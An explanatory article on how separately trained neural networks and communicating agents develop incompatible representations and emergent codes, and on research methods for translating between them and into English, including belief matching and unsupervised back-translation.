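# Translating between the learned representations and emergent languages of different AI systems

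## What do AI systems fail to share when they are trained apart?

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, represents every picture or sentence as a list of numbers. Two networks trained separately produce different lists for the same picture, even when they have the same design and learn from the same data. Software agents trained to cooperate on a task can also develop their own message system, which neither people nor agents from another training run can read. Researchers in several fields compare these number lists and message systems and build translations between them, sometimes into English and sometimes directly from one machine's system into another's. Their work raises an older question about how much two systems need to have in common before they can share meaning, and whether one of them has to give up its own way of dividing up the world.

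### Vectors and their arbitrary coordinates

A model's encoder turns an input into numbers. An image encoder takes the pixel values of a photograph, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A *representation* is any pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for an input. An *embedding* is a single list, or vector, that stands for a whole image or text. A vector of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a space nobody can picture, but distances there work the same way. Training tends to put inputs close together when they are alike for the purposes of the task, such as placing a cat near a dog and far from a truck.

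Suppose system A represents each input as a point (x, y), and system B has learned the same arrangement of points rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so B represents the same input as (−y, x).

| Input | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| dog | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| truck | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

In both systems the cat is about 1.4 units from the dog, the dog is exactly 5 from the truck, and the cat is about 5.4 from the truck. A and B therefore encode the same similarities between the three. But the coordinates differ in every row of the table, so vectors from A can't be compared directly with vectors from B. For example, the vector in B closest to A's vector for the cat, (3, 1), is the one for the truck.

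Ordinary training does not fix the orientation of a network's representation space. Training adjusts a network to lower a score called the loss. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out that the loss for embedding models usually depends only on distances or dot products. (A dot product measures similarity by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results.) Rotating or mirroring the whole space therefore leaves the loss unchanged. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) give the matching argument for a classifier, whose last layer computes Wh + c, where h is the representation, W a table of weights and c a list of constants. If a rotation Q turns h into Qh, changing the weights to WQᵀ keeps the output the same, because Qᵀ undoes Q and so WQᵀQh = Wh. Which of these equivalent solutions a network reaches depends on accidents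 such as its random starting weights.

Li and Ni also measured the effect. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier three times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. They took each of the 512 numbers in the representation and correlated its values across the test images between runs. The average correlation was 0.003, so the seventeenth number in one run doesn't help predict the seventeenth in another. Distances between pairs of images, however, correlated at 0.823. When they fitted a single rotation or reflection on half of the test images and applied it to the other half, the number-by-number correlation rose to 0.813, which shows that most of the disagreement between the runs came from the orientation of their representations.

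The difference between separately trained networks is mostly a rotation of their coordinates, but probably not entirely. Li and Ni note that the rotational symmetry is only approximate in their network, because its features cannot be negative and rotating them would usually make some of them negative. Researchers dispute how well a simple rotation describes the difference between other networks. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) retrained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, several times on handwritten digits, and found nearly the same layout each time under different coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compared five differently seeded copies of each of several autoencoders, and challenges the assumption that the spaces are related mainly by angle-preserving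 maps such as rotations. Models with different designs can also differ in the number of dimensions, scale and curvature of their spaces, which *SEMASIA* (2026), a dataset of such representations, lists alongside orientation.

The mismatch is a practical nuisance for anyone who runs these systems. Maystre and colleagues retrained a film recommender on successive six-month windows of ratings, then used vectors from a later version to search for similar films among vectors from an earlier one. The search failed without conversion, even though both versions were trained with the same method on overlapping data.

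### How two agents invent a code

Nobody outside a network has to read its coordinates, so nothing pushes different networks to use the same ones. Messages are meant to be read, and agents that train together come to agree on what their messages are for. Agents outside the group don't share that agreement.

The philosopher David Lewis analysed the simplest case in his 1969 book *Convention*. He started from examples like Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant "by land" and two meant "by sea" (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts, and both win if the act suits the state. For example, the sender might see either a cup or a key and send either X or Y, two symbols that mean nothing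 at the start.

| Object the sender sees | Symbol in protocol 1 | Symbol in protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cup | X | Y |
| key | Y | X |

A pair that uses protocol 1 on both sides wins every round, and so does a pair that uses protocol 2. A sender from the first pair and a receiver from the second lose every round. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, points out how odd this failure is. The sender's symbols carry full information about the object, and the receiver responds to each symbol consistently, but it always picks the wrong object. A two-entry dictionary that translates one protocol's symbols into the other's would fix the problem.

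Since swapping the symbols on both sides changes nobody's winnings, there is no reason for one protocol to arise instead of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most accounts hold that conventions have alternatives that are in some sense equally good. Chance decides which protocol arises, and even very simple learners can arrive at one. In one of Skyrms's models, the sender keeps an urn of coloured balls for each object and draws a ball to choose a symbol, while the receiver keeps an urn for each symbol and draws a ball to choose an object. After a success, each adds another ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from. Skyrms reports a proof that, with two objects, this process ends in a working protocol with probability one, without the players needing a language of thought beforehand.

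In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) replaced the urns with neural networks and the two objects with photographs of 463 everyday things. The networks played a *referential game*, in which the sender describes a target and the receiver must pick it out from several candidates, in this case two.

1. **Sender.** The program draws two photographs, say a cat and an apple, and makes one of them the target. The sender receives both as vectors from an image encoder that had its training beforehand, with the target always first.
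2. **Message.** The sender computes a score for every symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100 and draws one symbol, with higher odds for higher scores.
3. **Receiver.** The receiver gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order. It turns all three into vectors in a space of its own, takes the dot product of the symbol with each photograph, and points to one of them by another weighted draw.
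4. **Reward.** If the receiver points to the target, both agents get 1. Otherwise both get 0.
5. **Update.** A learning rule called REINFORCE changes the weights of both networks so that choices which earned a reward become more likely.

The two networks share no weights, and nobody tells them what any symbol should stand for. After 50,000 training games they picked the right photograph in 99 to 100 per cent of test games. The message system that such training produces is an *emergent protocol*, which *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) calls an emergent language. The game has many variants. In a reconstruction game, which the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) treats as a close relative, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the target from the message alone.

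### Symbols or raw numbers

A communication channel between agents is discrete if it carries symbols from a fixed list, and continuous if it carries vectors of arbitrary numbers. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced DIAL, an influential continuous system in which the correction signals used in training flow from the receiver back through the message to the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, argue that this makes the two agents a single large network, with the message as one of its layers. Discrete symbols block these signals, so each agent learns from the reward alone and has to treat its partner as part of the environment, much as people do.

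This makes discrete protocols a better model of separate minds, but they are harder to train. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, found that the usual workarounds performed poorly compared with continuous messages. They got better results by quantizing the messages, which means rounding continuous values to a limited set of levels. The penalty may depend on the task, since *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that discrete messages did about as well as continuous ones while using a much smaller vocabulary. An outsider would need something like a dictionary to interpret a discrete protocol, but with a continuous one would again face the problem of arbitrary coordinates.

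Most agents built on today's language models avoid both problems because they write to each other in ordinary text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen research systems that instead pass internal states directly from model to model, which can save computing time and keep detail that a written message would drop. People cannot read these states, and a second model cannot use them unless the two models share a coordinate system or something converts between them. Another survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), lists exchange across different model families as an ability that researchers are working towards.

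### Three routes to understanding

One system can learn the code that another already uses, so that only the newcomer has to be trained. One method that Maystre and colleagues tested on their film recommender penalises a new version, during training, for placing films far from where the old version placed them. Language models that communicate in English are also a case of this, except that the code they have all learned comes from people rather than from one of the models.

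Alternatively, both systems can build a new code together, as agents in a referential game do from scratch. This treats the systems equally, but they must train together, and the resulting code fits the task they trained on and may not work for other tasks.

The remaining option is to put a translator between two finished systems. *SEMASIA* describes the usual method for vectors, which is to collect paired data (examples for which both systems' vectors are available) and fit a map from A's vector for each input to B's. Neither system needs retraining. The difficulties are getting the pairs and the number of translators, since ten systems need ninety to translate between every pair in both directions. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) mentions recent work that reduces this number by using one shared set of coordinates for several models. Ten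 systems would then need only twenty maps, one in and one out for each.

### Adopting a code and adopting concepts

A cook can learn that botanists count the tomato as a fruit, and call it one when talking to them, while still treating it as a vegetable in the kitchen. The cook has adopted the botanists' code but not their concept, which would mean grouping ingredients differently when cooking.

A system can use another's coordinates or symbols without changing its own concepts. If system B in the rotation example turns its vectors back by 90 degrees before sending them, they match A's coordinates exactly, and the distances between vectors inside B stay the same. If B instead moved its truck next to its dog because another system had them side by side, B would be changing what it treats as similar, and therefore its concepts. *Assimilation* means that one system gives up its own concepts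 for the other's, which goes well beyond using the other's symbols or coordinates.

In the cup-and-key game, the two protocols differ only in their labels. With a third object, a spoon, and still only two symbols, protocols can also differ in how they group the objects. One sender might use X for the cup and Y for the key or the spoon, while another uses X for the cup or the key and Y for the spoon. No relabelling turns one of these protocols into the other, yet with either one, a sender and receiver can win two rounds in three, which according to Skyrms is the best possible result with three states and two signals.

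A pair's success at a task does not show how it groups objects. Lazaridou and colleagues tried two designs of sender. One, built to compare the photographs feature by feature, used as many as 58 symbols, and the objects that shared a symbol often came from the same everyday category, such as weapons or mammals. The simpler design used 2 symbols, seemingly for a rough split between living and non-living things. It succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the other design. Two symbols can be enough because choosing between two photographs takes only one bit of information.

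Even the rough split may be too generous a reading. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2018 follow-up in which Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on photographs in the same game and then tested them on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well as before. Noise contains no dogs or apples, so the symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual properties, such as which image is brighter, and a dictionary compiled from the photograph games would have listed the wrong nouns. These agents shared a code without sharing human concepts. It is harder to say whether they shared concepts with each other, because the game only tests whether the receiver chooses correctly. In the 2016 version, both agents also processed the photographs with the same image encoder, so they had a good deal in common before the first message.

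## When do two messages from different systems mean the same?

Building a translator between two codes requires a standard for a good match. For human languages, that standard usually comes from parallel text: a French phrase is a good translation of an English one if the two regularly appear in the same places in translated documents. No such documents exist for a protocol that two agents invented during training. Pairing each symbol with the noun people would use for the same photograph can also give badly wrong translations, as it would have for Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, which could communicate about images of pure noise.

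Warren Weaver and Claude Shannon distinguished three levels of communication, according to *From Semantic Communication to Semantic-aware Networking* (2020): whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether that meaning affects the receiver's conduct in the desired way. Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication*, gives an example in which only the first level succeeds. A presentation looks wrong on a new laptop although every bit of the file is intact. *Knowledge-Driven Semantic Communication Enabled by the Geometry of Meaning* (2023) distinguishes the second level from the third with the example of a sender who wants the listener to turn the oven on, and so needs the listener to act on the message as well as understand it.

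Two messages could count as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation (belief matching) or to the same actions (action matching). Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) set out both standards in *Translating Neuralese* and showed that messages can be equivalent by one standard but not the other.

### The same belief or the same action

One example uses three shapes and two languages. The first language has a name for each shape, while the second distinguishes only between shapes with few sides and shapes with many.

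| Shape | Size | Word in the fine language | Word in the coarse language |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle | large | triangle | few |
| pentagon | small | pentagon | many |
| hexagon | large | hexagon | many |

Only the speaker learns which shape is the target, and each shape is equally likely. The listener hears one word and must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. Suppose the speaker says "hexagon" in the fine language, but the listener knows only the coarse one. The translator has to choose between "few" and "many".

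Belief matching picks "many". The listener then gives the pentagon and the hexagon a probability of one half each, which is as close to the truth as the coarse language allows. But the small pentagon and the large hexagon require different levers, so the listener has no reason to prefer either lever and will pull the wrong one about half the time.

Action matching picks "few". The listener wrongly concludes that the target is the triangle but correctly pulls the lever for a large shape.

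If the listener flips a coin after hearing "many", the players win two rounds in three on average with belief matching, the same rate as two speakers of the coarse language playing together. With action matching they win five in six, and the extra wins come from misleading the listener about every hexagon.

Andreas and colleagues accept that action matching would be the natural choice if cooperation were all that mattered. They chose belief matching because they also wanted people to understand what learned agents are doing. Someone who reads "few" for every hexagon will pull the right levers and still be wrong about what the agent saw. That error starts to matter when the task changes, for example if the listener has to name the shape.

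Neither translation lets the listener tell a hexagon from a pentagon. Speakers of the coarse language would first need to learn the distinction and a word for it. They could add both to what they already have, so learning the distinction wouldn't amount to assimilation.

### Scoring a translation

The agents in *Translating Neuralese* send each other vectors of 64 numbers. Andreas and colleagues call this kind of language neuralese, and they wanted a dictionary that matches such vectors with short English phrases. Nobody speaks both languages, but agents and people can play the same game, so researchers can describe both groups' situations in the same terms.

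Write x for the speaker's situation, c for what the listener can see, and z for the message. A listener who knows how speakers behave can work backwards from the message with Bayes' rule. Each possible situation gets a weight that depends on how likely it was beforehand and how likely a speaker in it would be to send z. The result is the belief distribution:

β(x | z, c) = p(z | x) p(x | c) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′ | c)

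The sum runs over every situation x′ that the speaker might be in. After "many", for example, the triangle gets probability 0 and the other two shapes get ½ each. Andreas and colleagues use this calculation as a model of a listener and don't claim that people or agents carry it out. They cite earlier work in which both people and suitably trained networks behaved roughly like Bayesian reasoners.

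To compare two beliefs they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x) ln [β(x) / β′(x)]

The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical, and it grows as β′ gives less probability to situations that β treats as likely. A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain that the shape is the hexagon, while a listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of ½. The divergence is therefore ln(1/½) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the second message is "few" instead, the divergence is infinite, because the listener then gives the hexagon zero probability.

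Two messages can match in one context and differ in another. If the listener can see that the target is either the triangle or the hexagon, "many" identifies the hexagon just as well as "hexagon" does. The final score is therefore an average over contexts:

q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c)) | z, z′]

Here β(z, c) is the whole belief distribution after message z in context c. The average gives most weight to situations where speakers of the two languages are likely to use z and z′. The translation of z is the message z′ with the lowest q. In a version of the game where the listener sees two candidates, with the hexagon paired equally often with the triangle and the pentagon, q for "hexagon" and "many" falls from 0.69 to about 0.35.

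No shape would prompt both "hexagon" and "few", so the exact formula has nothing to average over. Real agents' messages are less sharply separated. Andreas and colleagues added random noise to the agents' messages during training, partly to smooth the estimates of which messages go with which situations.

Computing q exactly would mean summing over all possible situations of both players, which is usually impractical. The algorithm estimates it from samples instead:

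1. Draw a situation for the speaker and one for the listener from the game's known distribution.
2. Keep the listener's situation fixed and draw several other situations that the speaker might have been in, as distractors.
3. For a neuralese message and a candidate English phrase, compute the belief that each would give to the true situation and to the distractors. One network, trained to imitate the agent, supplies the probabilities for neuralese. Another, fitted to records of people playing, supplies them for English.
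4. Take the KL divergence between the two beliefs, weight it by how likely both messages are in the true situation, and average over many draws.
5. Do this for every phrase on a fixed list and keep the phrase with the lowest score.

The same procedure with the roles swapped translates English into neuralese. In both directions, it picks from messages already seen during play, so it cannot compose new ones.

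Andreas and colleagues compared belief matching with a more direct method, modelled on ordinary machine translation, which picks the phrase that people most often use in the situations where the agent sends z. If drivers in some game sent "ok" all the time, wherever they were, the direct method would tend to translate everything as "ok". Belief matching would avoid this error, because a listener learns nothing about the speaker's position from "ok" but may learn a lot from the agent's message.

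### What a low score guarantees

The score q doesn't depend on what the listener does, so a translation with a good score might still lead to bad play. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward for a simplified game in which the speaker sends one message, the listener takes one action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. They assume a rational listener, which chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. Their Proposition 1 states that if q is at most D, a listener who hears the translation earns on average at most √(2D) less than a listener who shares the speaker's language.

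The proof uses the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 2δ², so if the average divergence is at most D, the average δ is at most √(D/2). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from one belief to the other changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most δ.

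A listener who shares the speaker's language picks the best action under the original belief. Under the translated belief, that action's value is at most δ lower. A listener who hears the translation picks an action whose value under the translated belief is at least as high, but its true value may be up to δ lower than that. The second listener therefore loses at most 2δ in value compared with the first, and on average at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

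This guarantee is weak unless the translation is nearly perfect. When rewards run from 0 to 1, no listener can lose more than 1, and √(2D) reaches 1 at D = 0.5, so the bound is useless once D is half a nat or more. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a D of 0.69 nats and a bound of 1.18, but the actual loss on hexagons is 0.5. In the two-candidate version, the bound is 0.83 and the actual loss is 0.25. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, D must be no more than 0.005 nats, roughly the divergence between a 50–50 belief and a 55–45 one.

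Proposition 2 deals with people who play the same game in different ways. For example, some drivers might report their absolute position on the map and others their position relative to something else. Suppose that the different human strategies have no messages in common, and that one strategy contains an exact match (q = 0) for each of the agent's messages, while every message from the other strategies scores above zero. The translator will then use only messages from the matching strategy, even if hardly anyone plays that way, because it is defined to minimise q, which cannot go below zero. The direct method would instead favour the messages that most people use.

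Andreas and colleagues argue that disjointness, the condition that strategies share no messages, arises naturally in cases like the drivers' coordinates, or when some people describe colours by lightness and others by hue. The condition can also be relaxed to let two strategies share messages, as long as they never use the same one in the same situation. The translation is then a mixture of strategies that depends on the context. The requirement of an exact match seems harder to meet in practice, and the proposition doesn't cover approximate matches.

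### Colours, birds and cars

The experiments date from 2017 and used small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Two were referential games, in which the speaker had to indicate one of two colours in one game and one of two bird photographs in the other. In the third game, two cars on a grid had to reach their destinations without colliding, and neither driver could see the other. To collect human data for the driving game, Andreas and colleagues paid pairs of online workers to play 382 games. They told the workers that they were driving in thick fog and could send messages of one to three words.

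*Translating Neuralese* tested its translations by showing a listener a translated message and two situations, and having the listener pick the one the speaker had been in. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The listener was the agent for translations from English to neuralese, and a "model human" for translations from neuralese to English. The model human is a simple statistical model, fitted to human data, that scores how well the words of a message suit a situation and ignores their order. It agreed with real people 83 per cent of the time on colours and 77 per cent of the time on birds and driving. The table below gives the accuracies, and its last column shows how the same listener did with messages in its own language.

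| Game | Direction | Random translation | Direct method | Belief matching | No translation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Colours | agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Birds | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Birds | agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Driving | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
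| Driving | agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Belief matching did better than the direct method in every row. On colours, the model human did slightly better with translated neuralese than with real human descriptions. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective way of describing colours and that the translation preserved it. They may be right, but a three-point gap is hard to interpret when the listener only approximates a person. Translation into neuralese lost much more, perhaps because a short English phrase leaves out details that the agents normally send each other.

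Driving was harder, with the direct method doing worse than guessing and belief matching reaching only 0.57 and 0.61. Andreas and colleagues also measured how well an agent drove when its partner's messages came through a translator. The average reward was 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with the direct method and 1.54 with belief matching, compared with 1.93 for two agents with a shared protocol. Belief matching closed about a third of the gap between random translation and a shared protocol. The share of completed games varied little, at 0.64 for random translation, 0.67 for both the direct method and belief matching, and 0.71 for the shared protocol.

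These driving results show that belief accuracy and reward can be only loosely connected. From English to neuralese, belief matching was 16 points more accurate than the direct method, but its reward was only 0.05 higher. The test also used a recorded human driver, replaying a person's moves and messages from an earlier game regardless of what the agent sent back. A live partner might have adapted to a bad translation or been confused by it.

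### Starting from the goal

Belief matching requires records of how both parties behave in a world that someone can describe for both. Two machines that have never met don't have such records. In *Universal Semantic Communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. They approached this through the goal of communication, which puts their theory closer to action matching.

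In their theory, a *user* has a goal and a *server* might help achieve it. For example, a computer has to print a page without being told which format the printer accepts. The server is helpful if some strategy that the user has the resources to run would achieve the goal with it. This strategy has to work from any state the server may be in, so that failed attempts don't ruin later ones. A lock that jams permanently after one wrong code is not helpful in this sense. A *universal* user succeeds with every helpful server, without being told in advance which one it is dealing with.

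The method is trial and error:

1. List all the strategies that the user could run, each of which amounts to a guess about the server's language.
2. Try one of them on the server.
3. Check whether it is achieving the goal.
4. If it isn't, move on to the next.

The user must be able to tell, from what it can observe and compute, whether it is making progress. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) calls this ability *sensing*. For a task that ends, the user's check must almost never report success when the goal has failed, and with every helpful server, some user strategy must pass the check. A computer that can see the printed page can compare it with the original. But if the server secretly tosses a coin and the user's goal is to guess the result, the user has nothing to check its guess against, and trying more strategies won't help.

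Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, prove that for tasks that end, such a check is sufficient and necessary. If the user has a check, it can try strategies until one passes. Conversely, a universal user that stops only once it has succeeded already contains a check, because its decision to stop serves as one. They also show that the check often has to hold up against any server, including a malicious one. This is true for a broad class of goals when the possible servers include, for each server, every version of it that speaks through some efficient and reversible code, like the cup-and-key protocols with their symbols swapped.

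Goldreich and colleagues extend the theory to tasks that repeat forever, such as printing one job after another. A user that can sense progress can still succeed with any helpful server. It acts on its current guess and changes that guess when the evidence goes against it, so it makes only a limited number of mistakes. But in this setting, sensing is no longer necessary.

The original result concerned a user with limited computing power who wants a powerful server to solve a hard problem. An early version, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), shows that the user can get this help for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The user can check the server's answers to these problems through question-and-answer procedures that let a weak computer verify a strong one's answer. For problems outside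 PSPACE, every user will fail with some server that could have helped another user.

The main weakness of the search is its running time, which grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that can interpret the server. There are about a million possible programs of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits, and useful interpreters are much longer. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* argues that this exponential growth can't be avoided in general, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) acknowledges the problem as a principal criticism of the theory and looks for faster protocols for cases where the user and server have compatible beliefs.

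Goldreich and colleagues describe their solutions as feasibility results and advise against implementing them. The 2022 survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* credits the theory with laying the foundation for modern goal-oriented communication, but notes that the theory offers guidance only for very simple systems, such as a server and a printer.

The records that belief matching needs make the search much shorter. Ten symbols can be relabelled in about 3.6 million ways, and a user told only whether a whole relabelling worked may have to try a large share of them. With records from both sides, a researcher can score each symbol of one code against each symbol of the other, which takes 100 comparisons.

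### Is success enough for shared meaning?

Goldreich and colleagues identify the meaning of a communication with the goal it achieves. They trace this view to philosophers such as John Dewey and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein described a builder who calls out "slab!" or "brick!" and an assistant who brings the right object. Goldreich and colleagues also count a function that converts between two languages as a good translator for a given user and server if the user achieves its goal when its messages pass through that function. On this view, whether a printer understood a message depends only on whether the page prints correctly.

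*Towards Universal Semantic Communication* contains an awkward case for this view. Suppose a third party gives Alice and Bob rules for encoding their languages with some symmetric pairs of words swapped, so that Alice thinks "left" means "right" and "clockwise" means "counter-clockwise". If nothing else reveals the swap, their conversation makes sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan conclude that a theory has to count exchanges that look exactly like successes as successes. But Bob would still have false beliefs about what Alice sees, and an observer with access to both of their situations could discover this even though neither of them could.

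The shapes example gives a clearer reason to doubt that success is enough. In the lever game, translating "hexagon" as "few" always works, even though it leaves the listener with a false belief. If the listener must then name the shape, the same translation always fails. Success at one goal therefore shows only that the translation preserves what that goal depends on.

The two criteria become more similar as the range of goals grows. For example, the listener might have to choose between a certain reward of 0.75 and a gamble that pays 1 if the target is the hexagon and 0 otherwise. A rational listener takes the gamble after hearing "hexagon" but takes the certain reward after hearing "many", because the gamble is then worth only 0.5. A choice like this exists for any two different beliefs, because some event must be more probable under one than under the other, and the certain reward can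 be set between the two probabilities. Two messages that lead a rational listener to the same choices under every possible reward must therefore produce the same belief.

No experiment can try every possible reward, and most agents train on a single task. Success on one task is weak evidence of shared meaning, and success on varied tasks would be stronger. Comparing the beliefs that messages induce doesn't require as many tasks, but the result depends on which situations the researcher distinguishes. If the researcher recorded only whether a shape had few sides or many, "hexagon" and "many" would induce the same belief and receive a perfect score of zero.

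## Can agents' messages be translated into English without paired examples?

Belief matching needs records of people and agents playing the same game, and most emergent protocols have no such records. Unpaired data is much easier to get, because English text is plentiful and trained agents can produce as many messages as a researcher wants. Machine translation systems can sometimes learn to translate between human languages from unpaired text, and the same technique turns agents' messages into sentences that read like ordinary photo captions. However, it is hard to tell how much of each sentence came from the message.

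### Captions and labels as a bridge

Earlier methods relied on photographs that had both a message and a caption. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) had a trained sender describe 50,000 captioned photographs, then fitted a translation model to the pairs of messages and captions. They mainly wanted to measure how close the protocol was to human language, rather than to read it, and they used the quality of the translations after a short training as the score. They checked this score against *corpus transfer*, in which a language model trains first on agents' messages and then on a small amount of human text. With 2 million tokens (words or symbols) of each, starting with messages lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by an average of 24.6 per cent across ten languages. Protocols with better translation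 scores helped more, with a correlation of 0.83 for Hebrew. But starting with meaningless strings of nested brackets also helped, so corpus transfer is better evidence of shared structure than of shared meaning.

*Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) pairs single symbols with concepts such as "red" or "triangle". A program counts how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total count. A protocol with one symbol per concept would score 1. The agents' protocols scored between 0.23 and 0.73, mostly because one symbol often served several concepts. The method needs a list of the correct concepts for every message, which is easy to supply for coloured shapes but not for agents whose concepts are unknown.

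### Learning from unmatched text

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages into English without paired examples. The agents played referential games with MS-COCO, a collection of more than 100,000 everyday photographs with five human captions each. The sender saw only the target photograph and sent six symbols from an inventory of 64, followed by an end marker. The receiver had to pick the target out of ten photographs. The game had four versions, each with a different source for the nine other photographs, called distractors.

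| Game | Source of the distractors | Possible distractor for a giraffe | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | the whole collection | a fire hydrant | 80% |
| Inter-category | nine categories other than the target's | a surfer | 78% |
| Supercategory | the same broad group, such as animals | a cow | 77% |
| Category | the same category | another giraffe | 71% |

Untrained agents reached 14 per cent, slightly above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

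The translator worked from a pile of messages and a pile of captions. The captions described photographs from the same collection, but nothing told the translator which caption went with which message. Training had three stages:

1. **English.** A language model learns from a large amount of English text.
2. **Messages.** The same model continues its training on the agents' messages, so that one network represents both languages.
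3. **Translation.** The model practises *denoising* and *back-translation*. In denoising, the program shuffles, drops or blanks out some of the words in a sentence, and the model restores the original. This teaches it what a well-formed caption or message looks like. Back-translation teaches it to get from one language to the other.

In the inter-category game, for example, a sender saw a red and white double-decker bus and sent 56 25 25 9 9 9. Back-translation would use this message as follows:

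1. The model, which is still a poor translator, turns the message into English, perhaps as "a bus on a street". Nobody tells it whether this is right.
2. The English sentence becomes an exercise whose correct answer is the original message. The model translates the sentence back and gets, say, 56 25 25 7 7 7.
3. Training compares this attempt with the real message and adjusts the model so that its next attempt comes closer.
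4. The program also works from the other end. It takes a real caption, has the model translate it into symbols, and trains the model to recover the caption from them.

Each direction of translation therefore produces training examples for the other. The finished system translated this message as "A blue and white bus driving down a street."

A model can recover every message perfectly after a round trip through English and still get the meaning wrong. For example, it could swap buses and trains when translating messages into English, then swap them back when translating the English into messages. The error can be detected only because the resulting English has the wrong patterns, with trains stopping at traffic lights and buses running on rails. The method therefore depends on the captions and the messages having similar patterns. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (2022),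 which deals with human languages, adds another safeguard by having its model also play a communication game, which ties both languages to the same environment.

### Reading the scores

Levy and colleagues used the human captions to grade the finished translations. Their main measure, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference text. They took the best match among a photograph's five captions. Because BLEU measures wording, a translation with factual mistakes can still score well. One message about "a woman on a court with a tennis racket" became "a man on a court with a tennis racket", which shares almost every word with the caption.

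The CLIP score instead compares the translation with the photograph, using CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text. The score doesn't depend on how a particular person worded the caption, but it is only a rough measure of how well the translation fits the photograph.

| Source of the messages | BLEU | CLIP score | Word sequences not found in the training captions |
|---|---|---|---|
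| Inter-category game | 9.21 | 0.191 | 57% |
| Category game | 7.41 | 0.180 | 59% |
| Random game | 6.85 | 0.183 | 61% |
| Supercategory game | 6.08 | 0.176 | 70% |
| Untrained agents | 0.071 | 0.151 | 100% |

The inter-category game's lead in BLEU is much larger than the standard errors, which are below 0.5 for every game. Levy and colleagues suggest that distractors from other categories encourage the sender to convey what kind of thing the target is, as captions do. The differences in CLIP score between the games are within the standard errors of about 0.02, so they can't be used to rank the games. Human captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations are a little more than a quarter of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human score. The word-matching scores correlate only weakly with the CLIP score, at 0.26.

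The translations that Levy and colleagues print usually get the main subject or the setting right and the details wrong. For example, a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal became a child on a bed with a stuffed animal, and a table with a laptop and a second monitor became "A table with a laptop and a mouse." These examples come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are presumably worse.

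Levy and colleagues also trained the same system on Chinese captions, whose translations any Chinese reader can check. Its BLEU score was 5.65, lower than for any of the agents' protocols, possibly because there were only about 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from. At a BLEU score of around 6, this system can produce fluent sentences about the wrong animal. It translated a Chinese sentence about two zebras walking on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field."

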